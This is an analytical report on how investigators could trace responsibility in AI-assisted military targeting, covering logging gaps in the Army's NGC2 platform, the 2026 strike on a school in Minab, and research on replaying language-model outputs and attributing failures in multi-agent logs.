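**Access.** Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or job. An investigator often starts by asking who could have done something. Suppose someone removed a clinic from the map of protected sites at 14:10, in a division with 600 users of whom 12 should have been able to edit that map. With working access controls and no log, the investigator has 12 people to interview. With neither, there are 600, plus anyone who had broken in. (The example assumes that users could change entries as well as read them, which the published quotations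 leave open.)

The platform kept no log of users' actions, so an investigator could not use it to establish whether an officer had opened a correction before approving a strike, and would have to rely on people's memories. It recorded less about its users than the Aegis system on Vincennes did in 1988, when the ship's tapes captured individual button presses. Some of the applications may have kept their own logs, but an investigator would have had to find each one and match it to the others.

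The platform hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities, and three more each had over 200 that still needed assessment, some of which could have turned out to be harmless. Chiulli thought an adversary might gain "persistent undetectable access" to the platform. An intruder might then change a coordinate or delete a log entry, so an investigator could not rule out tampering. An officer who had made a mistake could also blame the software, and nobody could disprove the claim.

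Chiulli was applying fairly ordinary standards. U.S. Army (2024) guidance told security assessors to examine access control and logging in systems that the Army authorises once for use at many sites. The Pentagon's chief information officer (DoD CIO) says in a guide to managing access that even access that software grants automatically must be limited to what the job requires, auditable and revocable. In the memo, Chiulli blamed a "rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight. None of the three gaps depends on AI, and a shared map without AI would have had the same problems.

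Chiulli was concerned about spies, leaks and disloyal insiders, and logs good enough to catch them may not be enough to investigate a bad strike. A security team mainly needs to know who logged in and which files they opened. A strike investigator also needs to know what a program recommended and what was on the screen.

### The replies and later tests

The memo became public at the start of October 2025. Anduril told Reuters that the concerns had already been addressed in normal development and that the report was "an outdated snapshot". This is plausible, since nearly four weeks had passed and engineers can change access settings much faster than that. Palantir said, "No vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform." That could be true without contradicting Chiulli, who had assessed the combined system and the applications on it. If each supplier speaks only about its own product,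 problems in the connections between products remain unaddressed.

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the assessment had helped the Army sort the vulnerabilities by urgency and put mitigations in place. Collins (2025) went further than Garciga in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*. Pomerleau was more cautious in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, writing that the Army said it had mitigated several risks.

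In their quoted statements, Anduril and Garciga do not say when user logging began, what it covers or how long the logs are kept. No fix could recreate the records missing from the weeks before it.

The Army has tested NGC2 repeatedly since then, though mostly for things other than user logs. Breaking Defense's *What's next for Army's ambitious Next Gen C2 effort* describes plans to bring in "red teams" to play the enemy in two exercises with the 4th Infantry Division. The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, wanted them to find out whether an enemy could detect and target his troops from their radio signals. GAO reports that the Army's test command was satisfied with key capabilities after an exercise in January and February 2026, but left a review of system vulnerabilities for later events.

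At a larger test in the Mojave Desert in July 2026, Army officials told Axios that every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it. Army Cyber Command had also done its own assessments over the previous year. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and quarantined it automatically while staff checked whether an intruder had compromised it. This is the best public evidence that the Army can now see some of what happens on the platform. However, tools that detect unusual behaviour in an application do not necessarily record what its users do, such as a captain dismissing a warning.

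Some changes that help soldiers could make a log harder to interpret. Ellis said an earlier version of the tablet software made troops type long passwords repeatedly while wearing gloves in moving vehicles, so commanders had the vendors redesign it to need only one login. If a crew passes a tablet around, the log may record everything under the name of the person who logged in first, unless the security checks still running in the background can tell users apart. Some soldiers also lost access to parts of the platform, and others kept whiteboard maps as backups, so the log would have no entry for a decision someone made from a whiteboard.

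Outside oversight has focused on money and schedules. Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding* reports that the final version of the 2026 defence bill withheld half of the programme's funds until the Army explained its plans for procurement, testing, integration and fielding. GAO recommended a detailed fielding schedule and a life-cycle cost estimate, but its report does not mention the memo or user logs. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, does not list NGC2 among the Army programmes, though the prototype was less than three months old when that fiscal year ended. No outside body seems to have publicly confirmed that the logging gap is closed.

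### Who holds the logs

In June 2026, the Army chose Anduril to lead the common data layer. It said Anduril would continue to work with Palantir and would also use software from Raft. *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026) describes the contract that followed in October, which extends the data layer to I Corps in the Pacific. *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the Army also awarded nine companies a total of $93.6 million that month to build applications.

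One piece of information can therefore pass through several companies' products before an officer acts on it.

| Part of NGC2 | Supplier | A question that its records could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | More than 60 vendors | What did the user see and do, in which version? |
| Common data layer | Anduril (Lattice) and Palantir (Foundry) | Which data did each application receive, and when? |
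| Data registries and conversion tools | Raft | Did a value or label change between formats? |
| Servers, radios and satellite links | Various hardware suppliers | Did a correction arrive late because a link was down? |

Format conversion is easy to overlook. If one application labels an object "possible launcher" and the next has no field for uncertainty, the second may show only "launcher". Both companies' logs would be accurate, but only the record of the conversion would show where "possible" was dropped.

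Public documents do not show who stores these logs. The Army may keep them on its own servers, or a supplier may keep them in a cloud service, and the arrangement may differ between applications. Anduril says I Corps will have to work through "disrupted and intermittent communications", so some logs may stay on a vehicle's computer until the network returns. If the vehicle is lost before then, investigators could lose those logs too.

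Investigators also need to be able to read the logs. In 1988, Fogarty's analysts had the tapes from Vincennes but could not extract data from the display system the captain used. If only the supplier's engineers can decode a system's logs, the Army has to ask the supplier to interpret evidence that may implicate its own product.

The Army awarded the prototypes to Anduril and Lockheed Martin through "other transaction" agreements, which, as GAO notes, fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's standard purchasing rules. Any terms on records that the regulation might have supplied therefore depend on what the Army negotiated. Those terms would have to settle how long a company keeps logs, in what format, and whether a military investigator can copy them without the company's consent. The published descriptions of the agreements do not cover these points. Even without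 such terms, the Army has some leverage, because an authorising official like Chiulli can refuse to approve a system for use.

More vendors are likely to supply software for the Army's network. *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a plan to bring their software onto the network faster by having AI vet the code in an isolated environment. This could reduce the number of unassessed applications, but it would also give investigators another AI system to trace, since they might need to know which version of the vetting tool had approved a faulty program.

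### When the supplier or the model changes

The Army has already replaced one supplier's data layer. The 25th Infantry Division was using Lockheed Martin's version when the Army chose Anduril after nearly a year of parallel development. The division is now moving to the common system. Suppose an artillery accident during an exercise in April 2026 led to an inquiry in 2027. The investigators would need the logs from Lockheed Martin's system, software that can open them, and perhaps an engineer who remembers how the system worked. The Army may have arranged for this, but its announcement of the change is about the new system.

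Individual applications can disappear too. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reports that the Army is expanding NGC2 to more units but that some parts of the prototype may not move forward. Anduril argues that "no single company should control every element" of the Army's command software. That is a good argument for competition, but each time the Army replaces an application, someone has to remember to save the old records.

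The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic forced the military to change AI models during a war. In February, Claude was the only AI model available on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). An investigator could therefore infer which company's model answered a question on those systems that month, but not which version. On 4 March, the Pentagon notified Anthropic that it had designated the company a supply-chain risk.

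The dispute affected targeting software. Janes' *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* quotes Colonel Arlon Smith, who said on 20 March that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven. Three days earlier, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) had reported that US forces were still using Anthropic's products in operations in Iran and that even starting the transition would take more than a month. So different units could have been using different language models in Maven that spring. Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) suggests that these differences could last until September 2027. It is not publicly known whether the military had finished replacing Claude by early December 2026.

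A contract or a unit's start date would not show which model had answered a question in this period, especially when the supplier can switch models easily. Lockheed Martin, for example, told Fortune (2026) that none of its work depended on a single language-model vendor.

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that experienced users had built their own workflows and learned which of Claude's answers needed checking. Kahn, who studies automation bias, worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made new ones. If a unit changed the model behind a workflow but kept the workflow's name, the log entries before and after the switch could look identical. An investigator would need the workflow's instructions and the date of the switch to judge whether an analyst had checked an answer sensibly.

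Saved questions and answers remain readable after a supplier leaves, but the model that produced them may be unavailable, because the developer of a closed model usually controls its old versions. The designation could also complicate a contractor's use of an old version of Claude in a strike investigation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the designation covered only the use of Claude as a "direct part of" military contracts. Running the model for such an investigation might count, and Fortune reported that the Pentagon's own interpretation was unclear.

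## The strike on a school in Minab in 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval compound, and the US target database apparently still listed it as military. Bloomberg reported in June that an analyst had recorded a correction in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the target database.

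The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Most of what the public knows about the databases and the software comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, and official accounts of AI's role have changed.

### The morning of the strike

Saturday is a working day in Iran, so the school was open when the first bombs fell on the country at about 9:45 a.m. Boys studied on the lower floor and girls on the upper. At about 11:00, after a teacher saw that Tehran was under attack, the staff began to close the school and phone parents, many of whom did not get there in time.

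Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, reconstructs attacks from video, satellite images and 3D models. It puts the first explosions at about 11:22, counts nine strikes on the area in a minute and a half, and identifies the school as the fourth building hit. A United Nations fact-finding mission later gave a wider window, from 10:30 to 11:30, and counted seven detonation points. The activist site YAC News, summarizing the mission's report in *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), says two missiles hit the school a short time apart, the first exploding on the lower floor and the second on the upper floor, where children had moved.

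The number of decisions to trace depends on the length of that interval. A Red Crescent medic told Middle East Eye that the principal moved pupils into a prayer room after the first explosion and called their parents, and one parent said he had received such a call. Doing both would probably have taken longer than 90 seconds. If both missiles arrived within 90 seconds, planners had probably assigned two to the building before launch, and one decision covered both. A gap of many minutes would have left time for a separate decision to strike again. The US military has the missiles' launch times and flight plans, which would settle whether there was one decision or two.

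The death toll is also uncertain, but less so than the range of published figures suggests. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives the local prosecutor's count and a count by independent investigators. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reprints the UN's rounded figures, and Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* carries an Associated Press report with the number from Iranian state media.

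| Source | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor, Ebrahim Taheri | 156 | 120 |
| Independent investigators, cited by Shalev | 157 | 123 |
| UN News, in Global Issues | More than 150 | About 120 |
| Iranian state media, cited in Gulf News | 168 | Most of the dead |
| A letter from 120 House Democrats, 12 March | At least 175 | Many of the dead |

The prosecutor lists 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. The UN mission seems to have used the same total. It attributes at least 178 deaths to two American strikes that day, including 22 to the strike in the town of Lamerd, which leaves at least 156 for Minab.

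The higher figures probably date from the first days, when a provincial official said that 140 of the dead had been identified and 25 had not. Forensic teams later matched 62 body fragments to 32 pupils, so early totals may have counted some people twice. Nobody has found remains of three other children, who are presumed dead. Amnesty International cites official figures of 383 children killed in Iran up to 7 April, so this strike accounts for almost a third of them.

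### A school in a former naval compound

Local people say the school building was a military facility during the Iran-Iraq War, which ended in 1988. Satellite images from 2013 show it inside a walled complex that housed the headquarters of a naval brigade of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's ideological armed force. By October 2016, a new wall separated it from the rest of the complex. The school had three entrances of its own, with no military checkpoint. A football pitch appears in images from August 2017, and by 2018 the school's walls were pink and blue. The school also had a website and social media accounts.

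The separate wall, the street entrances and the painted yards together should have made an analyst doubt an old military label, and a web search would have confirmed the doubt. A football pitch alone would prove little, because bases have them too. The wall was built more than nine years before the strike, so analysts had time to notice it.

It is less clear how much of the compound next door was still in military use. Forensic Architecture thought the brigade's work there was probably administrative. Minab's mayor said the compound had been closed for about 15 years and all military personnel had left. He had an obvious reason to say so, but if he was right, the American record was wrong about the whole site, not just the school. The strikes also damaged a clinic that had been walled off from the compound in 2022 or 2023. The Guard's commander-in-chief had opened the clinic in January 2025,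 which suggests that the Guard had not entirely given up the area.

Human Rights Watch argued that if any neighbouring buildings were in military use, the Iranian authorities had put the school at unnecessary risk. That would not excuse an attack on the school itself, because the missiles did not stray from a target next door.

Public accounts do not establish whether the school had its own entry in the database or was one aim point under an entry for the entire compound. If a single entry covered everything inside the 2013 wall, an analyst could have noted that one building was now a school without changing the target's category.

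### The old entry and the correction in another tool

The first information from inside the US military came on 5 March, when its inquiry was just starting and two unnamed personnel told Reuters that US forces had probably carried out the strike. On 11 March, the New York Times reported the inquiry's preliminary findings that the United States was responsible and that Central Command had probably aimed at the school because of outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the armed forces with intelligence on foreign militaries.

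The coordinates were accurate, and the missiles hit the middle of the school. The description attached to the coordinates was out of date, so press accounts, which often speak of outdated "coordinates", are slightly misleading. Checking that the missiles would land where the planners intended would not have revealed the error.

Two unnamed people told the Washington Post that intelligence had tagged the building as a factory or an arms depot. Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters story, gives a different reason for the attack. It says that, according to the UN report, American intelligence indicated that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. UN News's summary of the report does not mention a commander. The claim is also hard to reconcile with an error in an old database entry, because a commander's presence would be fresh intelligence and would have reached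 planners by another route. The electronic target folder should show which reason the nominating officer gave.

Bloomberg reported in June that an American analyst had noticed the change and corrected it by 2019, nearly seven years before the strike. The correction went into one tool, but the planners' data came from another, so the case involves much more than neglect. Even if both programs had kept perfect audit logs, the analyst's tool would show a correction in 2019 and the target database would show no change to the entry. Neither log would contain an error message, because no transfer had been attempted.

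Responsibility for the failure depends on what the analyst did next. If the analyst filed a change request and a colleague rejected it or left it in a queue, an identifiable office was responsible. If the analyst reasonably believed that the tool would update the database by itself, whoever designed or approved the two systems was responsible. If the analyst knew that the tool was separate and did nothing more, the analyst was partly responsible. Public reporting does not show which of these happened.

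The missing link also makes it harder to say that the United States "knew" the building was a school. One analyst knew, and others could have found out by searching the right tool. The officer who approved the strike may not have had access to that tool or may never have heard of it.

### Warnings that the data were old

On 7 July, CNN reported that military intelligence systems had warned users that information about the target was outdated, and that the warnings had been ignored. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) attributes the account to three unnamed sources and says that senior military officials disregarded repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The sources thought this had contributed directly to the strike. CNN also reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike,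 according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

If this is right, a planner could have known that the entry was old without finding the analyst's note, so the misplaced correction was not the only problem. But a warning about age is much weaker than a correction, because it does not show what has changed, and many old entries, such as those for bridges, are still accurate.

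Investigators would therefore learn a lot from the number of warnings. Suppose that 600 of the first day's 1,000 targets carried one, and that each took two hours to check. Checking them all would take 50 analysts 24 hours each, and a commander might decide to waive the checks for the whole list. If only 20 targets carried a warning, the checks would take less than an hour per analyst, and it would be much harder to explain why they were not done.

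An analyst can ignore a warning by clicking past a notice on a screen, and a general can ignore one by going ahead after hearing that hundreds of targets need checking. The display logs could identify the analyst, but the general's decision might appear only in an email or the minutes of a meeting, or might not be recorded at all.

Officials later told Bloomberg that the haste arose because President Trump had asked in the last days of February for an overwhelming air assault, which left less time to compile targets. Forty-six senators, nearly all Democrats, had already asked in March how the military had used its no-strike list on the day of the strike. If the school was on that list, the attack should have been stopped even if the target database was wrong, but it is not publicly known whether the school was listed.

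### The missing names

Nobody has said publicly who validated the target, whether an intelligence agency vetted it, or who approved the strike. The approving officer may have signed off on a long list of targets without reviewing this building separately, in which case tracing the approval would lead only to someone who had approved the whole list.

If the staff who estimated collateral damage thought the building was a depot, they would have counted people living nearby and left out everyone inside. The estimate could then have been low even if they calculated it correctly. A record of who made the estimate, when they made it, and what they assumed the building was used for would show whether anyone had reassessed the site in the days before the war.

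The missiles were much easier to trace. Unnamed officials told Bloomberg that the military knew within hours that it was responsible, presumably because it had good records of what it had fired and where each missile was going. Central Command could not place the al-Qaim strike among that night's 85 strikes. In Minab, it could apparently match a missile to a building the same day, but it was still unclear why that building was on the target list.

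The United States was slow to disclose what it had quickly learned. On 7 March, a week after the strike, Trump said that Iran was responsible. He later suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks, though the United States is the only party to the war known to use them. Shalev reports that on 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of Central Command, conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In June, Trump said that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose.

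### What Forensic Architecture and Sky News could see

Forensic Architecture and the British broadcaster Sky News published their investigations on 16 July, after four and a half months of work. Sky News concluded that all the evidence pointed to the United States. Neither had access to American targeting records. They worked from videos, satellite images, survivors' accounts and public information about the school. From these they could establish details that an inquiry into databases might miss, including the order in which the buildings were hit and how clearly the site looked like a school.

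At 1:47 p.m., Iranian media began to report a strike on a girls' school, and more strikes hit the area at about 2:30. Forensic Architecture uses this timeline to argue that US forces had an opportunity to realise they had misidentified the site before the later strikes.

The military may have had little time to stop the later strikes. A Tomahawk flies at roughly 550 miles an hour, so one launched from 300 miles away to arrive at 2:30 would have left at about 1:57, ten minutes after the first reports in Persian. But the later weapons may not have been Tomahawks, and an aircraft could have been called off much later. The criticism would be stronger if American drones or satellites had shown children in the rubble before 2:30. Videos timed by Forensic Architecture show volunteers already digging there at 12:30. The military's damage assessment, with the time an analyst first opened the images,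 would show how soon someone could have stopped the later strikes.

The outside investigators could not reconstruct the decision. They could show that the building was recognisable as a school in 2018, but not whether any American analyst had looked at it that year.

### The UN mission's finding of recklessness

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel of three experts chaired by the Bangladeshi jurist Sara Hossain, published its report (A/HRC/63/61) on 17 September. The UN Human Rights Council set up the mission in 2022 to investigate Iran's treatment of protesters, and most of the report's harshest findings are about the Iranian government. The mission interviewed 73 people, not all of them about Minab, and used satellite images, video, munitions analysis and official Iranian statements. According to Shalev, it wrote to the US government three times and got no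 reply.

The mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", and that the damage did not come from a stray missile or an attack on the compound next door. Good physical evidence supports this conclusion. Two missiles hit the school directly, and weapons specialists confirmed that they were Tomahawks, which are precise. Human Rights Watch had published images of small round entry holes in the roofs of other buildings in the compound, which also suggest accurate aim.

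The Americans aimed at the building, but they may not have known it was a school. The mission did not say they knew, although a headline about an "intentionally targeted" school could easily suggest it. Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in satellite imagery, told NPR that these were precision strikes and that an error was the more likely explanation. An accurate missile aimed using an old database entry would cause this damage.

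Recklessness was harder for the mission to establish than the error itself. The mission found no evidence that the school was in military use and called it clearly identifiable. It judged that the failure to update the intelligence and confirm that the building was still a military objective went "beyond mere negligence" (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). It concluded that the United States had attacked "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", and found reasonable grounds to believe that this was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

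Awareness is the weak point, because a particular person must have been aware, and the mission had no American logs or messages and no witnesses from the targeting staff. It noted that credible civil society organisations agreed that failures of verification and outdated intelligence were the most likely cause of the error. This is reasonable, but those organisations had no access to the targeting records either, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if each had seen different evidence.

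The analyst's correction shows that someone in an agency knew, but not that the person who gave the order did. The warnings that CNN described would be much better evidence of what that person knew, if they were real and reached the right people. An officer who read "verify this again" and attacked anyway took a known risk, but an officer whose list no longer included the warnings may not have knowingly taken any.

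Not all lawyers were persuaded by the mission's finding. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) rejects the mission's legal reasoning. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. The finding is also not legally binding, and its standard of proof, "reasonable grounds", is lower than the one a criminal court would need to convict.

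The American government responded by criticizing the Human Rights Council. A White House spokesperson, Anna Kelly, said the council had been "spouting unserious nonsense for decades" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility and noted that the United States had withdrawn from the council. Neither statement, as Gulf News quotes them, disputes a specific fact about the school. The government could have answered the charge of recklessness by showing what checks it had made, but it did not release that evidence.

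### What part AI played

On 18 September, the day after the UN report came out, Bloomberg published the fullest account so far of the Pentagon's own inquiry. Unnamed officials described a "cascade of preventable failures", in which smaller bad decisions added up to the strike. They cited gaps in the information about the site, cuts to civilian protection staff, and an overreliance on AI. The Iranian state broadcaster Press TV repeated the phrase the next day in *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026).

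Early in the year, officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause, but later accounts mention both overreliance and a recommendation from Maven.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to. The early one fits a case in which an old entry caused the error and no program malfunctioned. Staff could still have trusted Maven too much in that case. If the software had read the entry, found a military depot close to a naval headquarters and recommended it, it would have worked as its developers intended. A hurried planner would still have seen the recommendation as a second opinion.

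"Maven recommended it" could also mean several things, and they differ a good deal in how much of the strike they would explain.

| What the software may have done | Records that would show it | How much of the error AI would explain |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed the DIA entry on a map | The version of the entry that Maven copied, and when | Very little, since a spreadsheet would have carried the same mistake |
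| Ranked the building above other targets | The ranking, its inputs and the candidates below it | Some, if planners would otherwise have left the school out |
| Labelled the building as military from images | The image, the model's version and its score | A lot, because the label would be a new mistake |
| Summarised a file and dropped its date or warning | The analyst's question, the documents used and the answer | A lot, if the analyst relied on the summary |
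| Made staff less careful | What they opened and how long they spent, with and without Maven | It depends on how carefully they checked other targets |

Public evidence suggests that Maven played some role in the war as a whole. A source familiar with the operations said that Maven and Claude processed large amounts of data. This does not show that either system processed data about the school. No public account appears to describe a language model answering a question about the building or a vision model labeling it.

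On 16 March, Amnesty International (2026) called for investigations to examine how the military might have used AI at each step, from gathering intelligence to taking precautions. This is a better question than whether AI caused the strike, because investigators can answer it from records. For example, Maven might have played a large part in the ranking but none in the intelligence.

Overreliance is the hardest of these to prove because it is a claim about what people would have done without the software. A useful test would compare how often staff rechecked old entries that Maven had recommended with how often they rechecked old entries on the same list that people had nominated by hand. If they rechecked 30% of Maven's entries and 60% of the others, the software probably made them less careful, unless Maven had been given the easier cases. If they rechecked 30% of both, the deadline would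 be a better explanation. The military should be able to make this comparison if its logs record the source of each nomination and any later checks.

Investigators could also run Maven again with the building's description corrected. If Maven no longer recommended the school, bad data would be enough to explain the original recommendation. If Maven still recommended it, for example because it stood beside a naval headquarters, the software would have a fault that correcting the description alone could not have fixed. Investigators would need the software and data as they stood on 28 February to run this test.

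The outdated entry is the best-supported cause so far. It appeared in the first findings and in every later account, and it could have led to the strike without any AI. The evidence that AI was at fault comes from unnamed officials describing an unpublished inquiry. They may well be right, but an official might blame the software to protect a commander, or an old database to protect the software. The public cannot tell which officials said what, or what documents they had read.

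AI may also have contributed in a way that the school's file would not show. Software that lets a small staff prepare many more targets also increases the number of old entries that need checking. If the number of people checking also falls, each target gets less attention, even if every algorithm works perfectly. It would then be fair to count AI among the causes, but people decided to use the extra speed without adding checks.

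### Central Command's changes

Central Command has since changed how it prepares targets, including by using more AI to check intelligence. This use of AI makes sense because a program can compare thousands of entries with recent images and public websites without getting tired, as people might on the night before a war. Such a program ought to catch mistakes like the one at Minab, where the school had painted walls and its own website.

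An AI would still need access to the right sources. If the tool that held the analyst's correction remains separate from the target database, an AI that checks only the database would find no contradiction in the entry. Connecting the two systems would have shown planners the correction in 2019, without any AI.

The program would also make mistakes. If a list of 1,000 targets contained ten misidentified sites, a program that caught nine of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the correctly identified sites would produce about 59 flags. People could examine 59 sites more thoroughly than 1,000. But one misidentified site would remain among the 941 that passed, and staff might look at it less closely than before because a second program had cleared it.

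According to CNN's sources, the existing systems had already produced warnings and people had ignored them. More warnings will help only if someone must deal with each one before the strike goes ahead, and if the record shows who did this and the reasons for their decision. The AI checker also needs its own log. Without one, investigators of the next mistaken strike will know that the AI cleared the target but not what information it compared.

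### The unpublished report

The Pentagon's inquiry is an administrative investigation of the kind the US Army calls a "15-6", which can lead to disciplinary action. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised a thorough investigation on 13 March, and the Pentagon moved it to a higher level. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. They could presumably see the target folder, the warnings and Maven's records, so they should be able to answer most of the questions outsiders cannot.

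*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand led 25 senators in demanding the findings on 13 July. The senators also wanted Central Command to explain how it would prevent another such strike. Some in Congress feared that the Pentagon would classify the report. Even then, lawmakers with clearance could use it to compare the officials' account of AI with the logs, though families in Minab would learn nothing from it.

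In mid-October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Hegseth had told staff to hold the report until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which relays the story, adds that the report had been nearly finished for months. If so, a lack of evidence did not cause the delay. On 9 November, when Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, cited the strike in an article of impeachment against Hegseth, the Pentagon still described its investigation as ongoing.

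A White House spokesperson said on 10 March that the Pentagon would release a full report. The Pentagon appears not to have done so by early December 2026, and no officer has been publicly named as the one who validated the school as a target or approved the attack.

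## Experiments on replaying AI outputs and finding which component failed

Investigators of the Minab strike could run Maven again with the school correctly described, to see whether it still recommended the building as a target. The result would mean little if the software gave different answers to the same request, as language models often do. Computer scientists have measured how much repeated runs differ, how well software can find the point where a group of AI models went wrong, and whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. None of their experiments used military systems. The tasks were mostly ones like answering questions from the web, fixing code and planning trips, so the results are only a rough guide for strike investigators.

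### What a replay needs

A fixed image classifier is relatively easy to replay. It consists of a file of numbers, called weights, and code that prepares the image and applies a threshold. An investigator who has the weights, code, threshold and original image can run it again. A compressed copy of the image from a briefing slide may produce a different label, because compression could have changed the pixels that led to the original one.

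A language model that consults databases needs much more.

| What to keep | Image classifier | Language model connected to databases |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights of the release in use | The same, though an outside supplier may hold them |
| Software | The code that prepares the image | The code that builds the prompt, and the search tool |
| Input | The original image | The developer's instructions, the earlier conversation and the question |
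| Retrieved data | None | The text of each document as it stood at that moment |
| Settings | The score threshold | The degree of randomness, the length limit and the tools switched on |
| Connected systems | None | The replies of every program that the model called |

In the invented strike on a food warehouse, an analyst questioned the assistant at 09:14, and the database was corrected at 09:20. If an investigator asked the same question at noon, the assistant would find the corrected entry and probably describe a food warehouse. The officer who approved the strike would then look careless, even though the assistant had originally described "an active depot". The investigator needs the text that the assistant retrieved at 09:14, because a saved link to entry 4471 would open the corrected version.

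A replay can use saved replies from databases and other programs in place of the live systems, so nobody has to rebuild the whole network. This works only while the model makes the same requests as before, because a new request has no saved reply.

### A thousand identical requests

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A setting called temperature controls how random each choice of token is. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so the same question should get the same answer every time.

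*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, shows that sending a language model the same request again often does not reproduce its answer, even at temperature zero. The company sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

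The differences start with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

A server processes requests from many users together in a batch. The size of the batch affects how the server divides each sum among its processors, and therefore the order of the additions. Because of rounding, a different order can change the last digits of the sum. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that change can reverse their ranking, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token. The same batch would give the same result again, but batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users cannot see or control.

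Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by making the server add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers then matched. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose by about 62%, from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a later version with an average slowdown of 34%.

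That seems acceptable for software that helps to choose targets, but someone has to turn the fix on before the strike. An investigator who turned it on afterwards would get the same answer every time, but it might not be the answer the analyst saw. Even with the fix, the output may change on a different chip or software version.

Without the fix, an investigator can run the request many times and count how often each answer appears. Suppose a log contains an answer that the model gives 0.8% of the time, as with "New York City". If the runs are independent, that answer has a 45% chance of not appearing in 100 replays. Failing to reproduce a logged answer is therefore weak evidence that somebody altered the log.

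Image classifiers use similar arithmetic, so their scores may shift slightly too. This would rarely matter. For example, a score of 0.71 would stay well above a threshold of 0.60.

### Naming the agent and the step

When several models work together, an investigator first has to determine which one to replay. Researchers call this failure attribution. They test whether software can identify the agent and step responsible for a failed task from the log of a team of agents, which are language models with assigned roles and tools.

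Researchers at Pennsylvania State University, Duke University and other institutions released the best-known test, Who&When, in 2025. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), it contains 184 failure logs, 126 from teams of AI agents that a program assembled and 58 from Magentic-One, a team that people designed. Over several rounds, human experts labelled the decisive error in each log, meaning the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

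The Who&When paper compared three ways of having a language model search a log for the error that caused a failure. The model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly split it in two and chose the half it judged to contain the error. The best accuracy was about 54% for identifying the agent responsible and 14% for identifying the step where the error occurred.

Results have since improved a good deal. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) describes a method that works backwards from the final answer. It links steps by following hand-offs between agents and looking for recurring numbers or phrases, then shows the model the linked steps in detail. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it identified the right agent in 69.6% of the 184 logs and the right step in 46.2% (85 logs). With GLM-5.3-Flash, it identified the right step in 86 logs.

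Luo and colleagues gave the software the correct answer to each task. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) withheld it in *BLADE*, and their percentages also work out to 86 correct steps. Both settings are relevant because a strike investigator will often, but not always, know the correct answer, for example that the building was a school.

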